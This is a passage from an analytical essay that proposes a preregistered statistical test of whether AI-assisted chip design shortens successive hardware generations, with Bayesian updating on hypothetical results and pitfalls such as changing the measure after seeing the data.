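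Nordhaus set a partial precedent with the tests on economic data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the working paper that became his 2021 article. But most of the data already existed when he chose the tests, so a critic could suspect him of choosing ones that suited his conclusion. Choosing tests now for chips that nobody has designed yet would avoid that suspicion.

### Rules someone could register today

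These rules would suit a test registered in December 2026. Other numbers would also do, as long as the author fixes them now.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Chips | New AI-accelerator architectures from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, on a leading process node, with at least 20% of the RTL new |
| Start of the clock | The day the previous generation has 10,000 chips in regular use |
| End of the clock | The day the next generation, begun after the start, has 10,000 chips in regular use |
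| Performance | Work per watt on a fixed set of AI models, using numbers of a fixed length |
| Complexity | Months divided by the number of performance doublings, reported beside the raw months |
| AI's share | Trials on randomly chosen blocks, with and without AI, in every generation |
| Spending | Engineers, design computing, test wafers and priority fees, with a correction fixed in advance |
| Unfinished projects | Stay in the results, as "longer than" their age at the reading |
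| Dates of reading | 30 June 2029 and 30 June 2031 only |

OpenAI's chips are a natural choice because the company's models could help design the chips they run on. Its models helped design Jalapeño, and according to OpenAI the engineering samples already run one of its coding models, so agents on Jalapeño could help design its successors. But one company's schedule can slip because a few engineers leave, so the test should include several firms. More may qualify later, since Axios reported in August that Amazon and Microsoft have their own AI chip designs and that Anthropic wants to start designing chips.

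The clock measures generation time, so a project counts only if the previous generation was already in use when the project began. In August 2026 OpenAI described its second chip as "deep in development" and its third as "taking shape", but it had not yet deployed its first, Jalapeño. Jalapeño therefore can't have helped design the second chip from the start. Firms usually keep start dates private, so an outsider would need their cooperation to check whether a project counts. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, and such a rule could also cover chips.

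A firm could shorten its generations by improving each chip less, so the complexity rule uses Ord's doubling time. A 17-month generation that improves performance by 50% has a doubling time of 17/log₂(1.5), or about 29 months, which is worse than a 24-month generation that doubles performance. The length of a generation still matters because it limits how often the loop can run.

The test must also show that AI caused any change. Wang warns against switching off ordinary automation for the teams that work without AI, since this would exaggerate AI's advantage. The comparison should also count the people who set up the agents and review their work. A further trial would run the same agents on the same budget, first on the old generation of chips and then on the new one. If the agents don't finish sooner on the new chips, shorter projects must have another cause, such as better AI models.

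Spending will probably rise along with AI's share of the work. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models, more customers and more revenue to reinvest. Suppose past projects show that doubling the staff shortens a generation by 15%. If a firm doubles its staff and cuts a generation from 24 months to 17, the extra staff alone would have cut it to 20.4 months. The test should credit AI with at most the further 17% reduction from 20.4 months to 17, rather than the full 29%.

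The test includes every project from the time it starts, even if it later fails. The results would then include programmes like those at Meta and Microsoft. Shan and colleagues say that these companies' AI chips had not got off the ground despite much longer efforts than OpenAI's.

### Four hypotheses and what they predict

The example below assumes that each generation doubles performance. In the third hypothesis, a 24-month generation consists of 14 months of design and 10 months of manufacturing and testing. Only the design time changes, halving with each generation.

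| Hypothesis | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 24 months | 24 | 24 |
| One-off speed-up | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Halving design, fixed manufacturing | 24 | 17 | 13.5 |
| Unbounded halving | 24 | 12 | 6 |

Real projects won't match any of these exactly. Suppose the measured lengths scatter around the true prediction in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 months, because of respins, luck and vague dates. An analyst who compares two hypotheses and picks the one that fits better will then choose wrongly this often:

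| Hypotheses compared | Error after two generations | Error after three |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration or one-off | 2% | 0.2% |
| No acceleration or halving design | 12% | 2% |
| No acceleration or unbounded halving | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Halving design or unbounded halving | 20% | 7% |
| One-off or unbounded halving | 50% | 16% |
| One-off or halving design | 20% | 19% |

Two generations are enough to distinguish a halved generation time from no acceleration. Distinguishing a one-off speed-up from unbounded halving requires a third, because both predict 12 months for the second.

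A third generation would barely help to distinguish a one-off speed-up from halving design times, since the two predictions are only a month and a half apart. A fourth would be no better, since the predictions are 12 months and 11.75 months. The dates of individual stages would help more. If manufacturing takes 10 months, a 12-month generation leaves only two months for design, whereas the halving hypothesis predicts seven months of design in the second generation. If manufacturing has become faster, the factory dates will show it.

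### Updating on an invented result

Suppose an analyst starts with the probabilities in the first column of the table below. Unbounded halving gets 5% because its fourth generation would take three months, while a factory pass for test chips and another for production now take about four to nine months. Suppose the second generation then takes 18 months and the third takes 15.

By Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies each probability by

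exp(−(measured − predicted)² / (2 × 3²))

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the second generation, halving design missed by one month and gets a factor of 0.95. The other three missed by six months and get 0.14.

| Hypothesis | Before | After 18 months | After a further 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 50% | 20% | 0.3% |
| One-off speed-up | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Halving design, fixed manufacturing | 25% | 70% | 92% |
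| Unbounded halving | 5% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

The 92% is too high because the analyst considered only one size of one-off speed-up. A single drop to 17 months, giving 24, 17 and 17, fits the result almost as well as halving design does. If the analyst had given that version half of the 20% at the start, halving design would have ended at 71% and the two one-off versions together at 29%. The registration should spread the one-off hypothesis's probability over a range of sizes. The hard part of testing Vinge's hypothesis is showing that a moderate speed-up repeats, and this result would be only modest evidence that it does.

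### What a finite record cannot settle

Without strong assumptions about the form of the pattern, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm singular growth nor rule it out. As Ord explains, whether growth is singular depends on the sum of all the generation times, including those still to come. Generations of 24, 12 and 6 months could continue with 3 and 1½ months, or stay at 6 months forever. Three generations of 24 months could be followed by a long series of halvings.

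Near the borderline between trends that reach a singularity and trends that don't, even a long record would help little. Suppose the *n*th generation takes 24/*n* months, giving 24, 12, 8, 6, 4.8 and so on. This schedule never reaches a singularity. If the *n*th generation takes 24/*n*^1.1 months instead, the series begins 24, 11.2, 7.2, 5.2, 4.1 and has a finite sum, so a singularity would arrive after about 21 years if improvement continued without limit. The two schedules differ by less than a month in every generation, which is smaller than the three-month error in the measurements.

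An analyst can get a definite answer by assuming, for example, that each generation takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Three measurements then give an estimate of the fraction. But the prediction of a singularity would come from the assumption that the fraction never changes, which no measurement supports.

Ord still thinks measurements can count as limited evidence. One useful quantity is the elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. A value above 1 favours an explosion and a value below 1 counts against it. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times could fall. Chip engineers can investigate generation times directly by asking which factory steps could go faster.

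A finite record also supports conclusions that are more useful for planning. It can show how much generations shortened during the test and rule out a particular schedule, such as generations of 24, 12 and 6 months. Combined with a known minimum generation length, it can put an upper limit on future improvement. If that minimum is 10 months, for example, chips that double in performance each generation could improve at most 64-fold in five years.

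### How far each result should change belief

Evidence is strong when one hypothesis makes it much more likely than another does. The table gives rough judgements of how much each result should multiply the odds. The middle column covers whether AI shortens hardware generations at all, and the right-hand column covers whether the shortening repeats. The bell-curve arithmetic can produce factors in the thousands, but the dates could be wrong or the list of hypotheses could be incomplete, so no factor in the table exceeds 20.

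| Result | Odds of any speed-up, against none | Odds of a repeating speed-up, against a one-off |
|---|---|---|
| Two successive generations each take at least 20% less time than the last, in all four firms | × 20 | × 10 |
| The same agents finish matched work 20% sooner on each new generation of chips | × 3 | × 5 |
| A firm that has set a speed record beats it with its next new architecture | × 3 | × 1.5 |
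| One firm reports a single fast tape-out | × 2 | × 1.1 |
| AI designs a small processor that nobody manufactures | × 1.1 | × 1 |
| A firm starts launching chips every year | × 1.1 | × 1 |
| One generation is much shorter, but the next two are no shorter still | × 10 | ÷ 10 |
| Three generations take equally long, although AI drives the work | ÷ 20 | No bearing |
| Three generations take equally long, and AI does little of the work | ÷ 1.2 | No bearing |

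AI "drives the work" here if the trials suggest that projects would take at least twice as long without it.

A single fast tape-out is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems. If nothing has accelerated, and design times average 24 months with a standard deviation of 3, the fastest of 50 projects would still take only about 17 months, close to Jalapeño's 16. The public mostly hears about the fast projects because firms seldom mention their ordinary ones. With the starting probabilities in the example, a fast tape-out would raise the probability of some speed-up from 50% to 67%. If there is a speed-up, the probability that it repeats would rise only from 60% to 62%, because a one-off gain would produce the same record.

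VerCore is a real advance in what agents can do, but it is even weaker evidence about the pace of hardware. An agent could probably have designed such a core by 2026 whether or not large chips were about to arrive faster. According to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, VerCore's makers think a production-ready design would still need a team of five to ten experts. They also found that the agent sometimes pursued faults in ways a human engineer would avoid, and that its computing needs grew non-linearly with the design's complexity.

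A result should count only once, so a fast tape-out, the company's announcement of it and an analyst's article about the announcement are one piece of evidence. OpenAI's area savings on Jalapeño are separate evidence, but they concern the quality of the chip rather than the speed of its design. They show faster hardware progress only if each generation improves by more than it would have without AI and takes no longer.

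### Mistakes that would spoil the test

Changing the measure after seeing the results is the easiest way to get a false positive. An analyst who tries five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of finding acceleration where there is none. Checking the results after every project creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues warn that their error rates apply to one decision at a fixed point, and that repeated testing requires a separate adjustment for false alarms. With two readings, the analyst could allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm at each.

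Treating the time between releases as design time could make the one-off hypothesis look perfectly confirmed. Nvidia's data-centre releases from 2022 to 2026 came roughly 24, 12 and 12 months apart, as the hypothesis predicts, but its new architectures were still two years apart. Under the rules above, neither the 2025 upgrade nor Jalapeño's second version would count as a generation.

Counting announcements has a similar effect, since a growing industry announces more fast projects even if the typical project takes as long as before. The test avoids this by listing projects when they begin. Adding planned chips to the record would also be a mistake, because a company can announce an earlier date without designing anything faster.

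The registration should name the narrower claim under test, that AI-driven design makes successive hardware generations shorter, so that sceptics don't treat slow hardware as refuting every form of Vinge's hypothesis. If generations stay the same length, that is strong evidence against a feedback loop through chip design only if AI was driving the design. Even then, AI could still improve quickly through better software on existing chips, and Vinge's hard takeoff would need no new chips.

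### When there will be enough generations

The test needs only two new chip generations, because the first, 24-month generation can come from past projects. If the clock starts in January 2027, the second generation will be in use by the end of 2027 if generation time halves, and by the end of 2028 if it stays at 24 months. The third will follow between the middle of 2028, if generation time keeps halving without limit, and the end of 2030, if it stays the same. The two dates for reading the results allow six months for delays.

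Some firms will be slower. Jalapeño's cycle is about 30 months, and at that pace the third generation would still be unfinished in June 2031. By then it would already have taken 24 months, long enough to make a repeating speed-up unlikely at that firm.

An analyst would need a fourth generation to distinguish a moderate one-off speed-up (24, 17, 17 and 17 months) from design time that halves each generation (24, 17, 13.5 and 11.75 months). That generation would arrive by the spring of 2031 on either schedule. With one chip family, the analyst would still be wrong about 15% of the time. Averaging four families would cut this to about 2% if their delays were independent. That assumption is optimistic because all four firms use TSMC, so a problem there could delay every chip at once.

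No number of generations can rule out an arbitrarily small acceleration, as Li and colleagues prove for their model. This is why the test needs a registered minimum effect, such as the 20% reduction per generation in the table of evidence. If the true reduction is only 5%, the test will probably miss it, and the analyst should report that no speed-up of the registered size occurred, rather than that there was no speed-up.

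Waiting for a confident verdict could also leave little time to prepare. In Li and colleagues' illustration for AI software, an ideal observer needs nine successive doublings to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate. Those doublings take 17 months on average, leaving less than two months before the model's singularity. Hardware would give more warning because of manufacturing delays, but anyone preparing for a fast software explosion would need to act on weaker evidence than this test requires. The period in which Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive ends with 2030, six months before the second reading.
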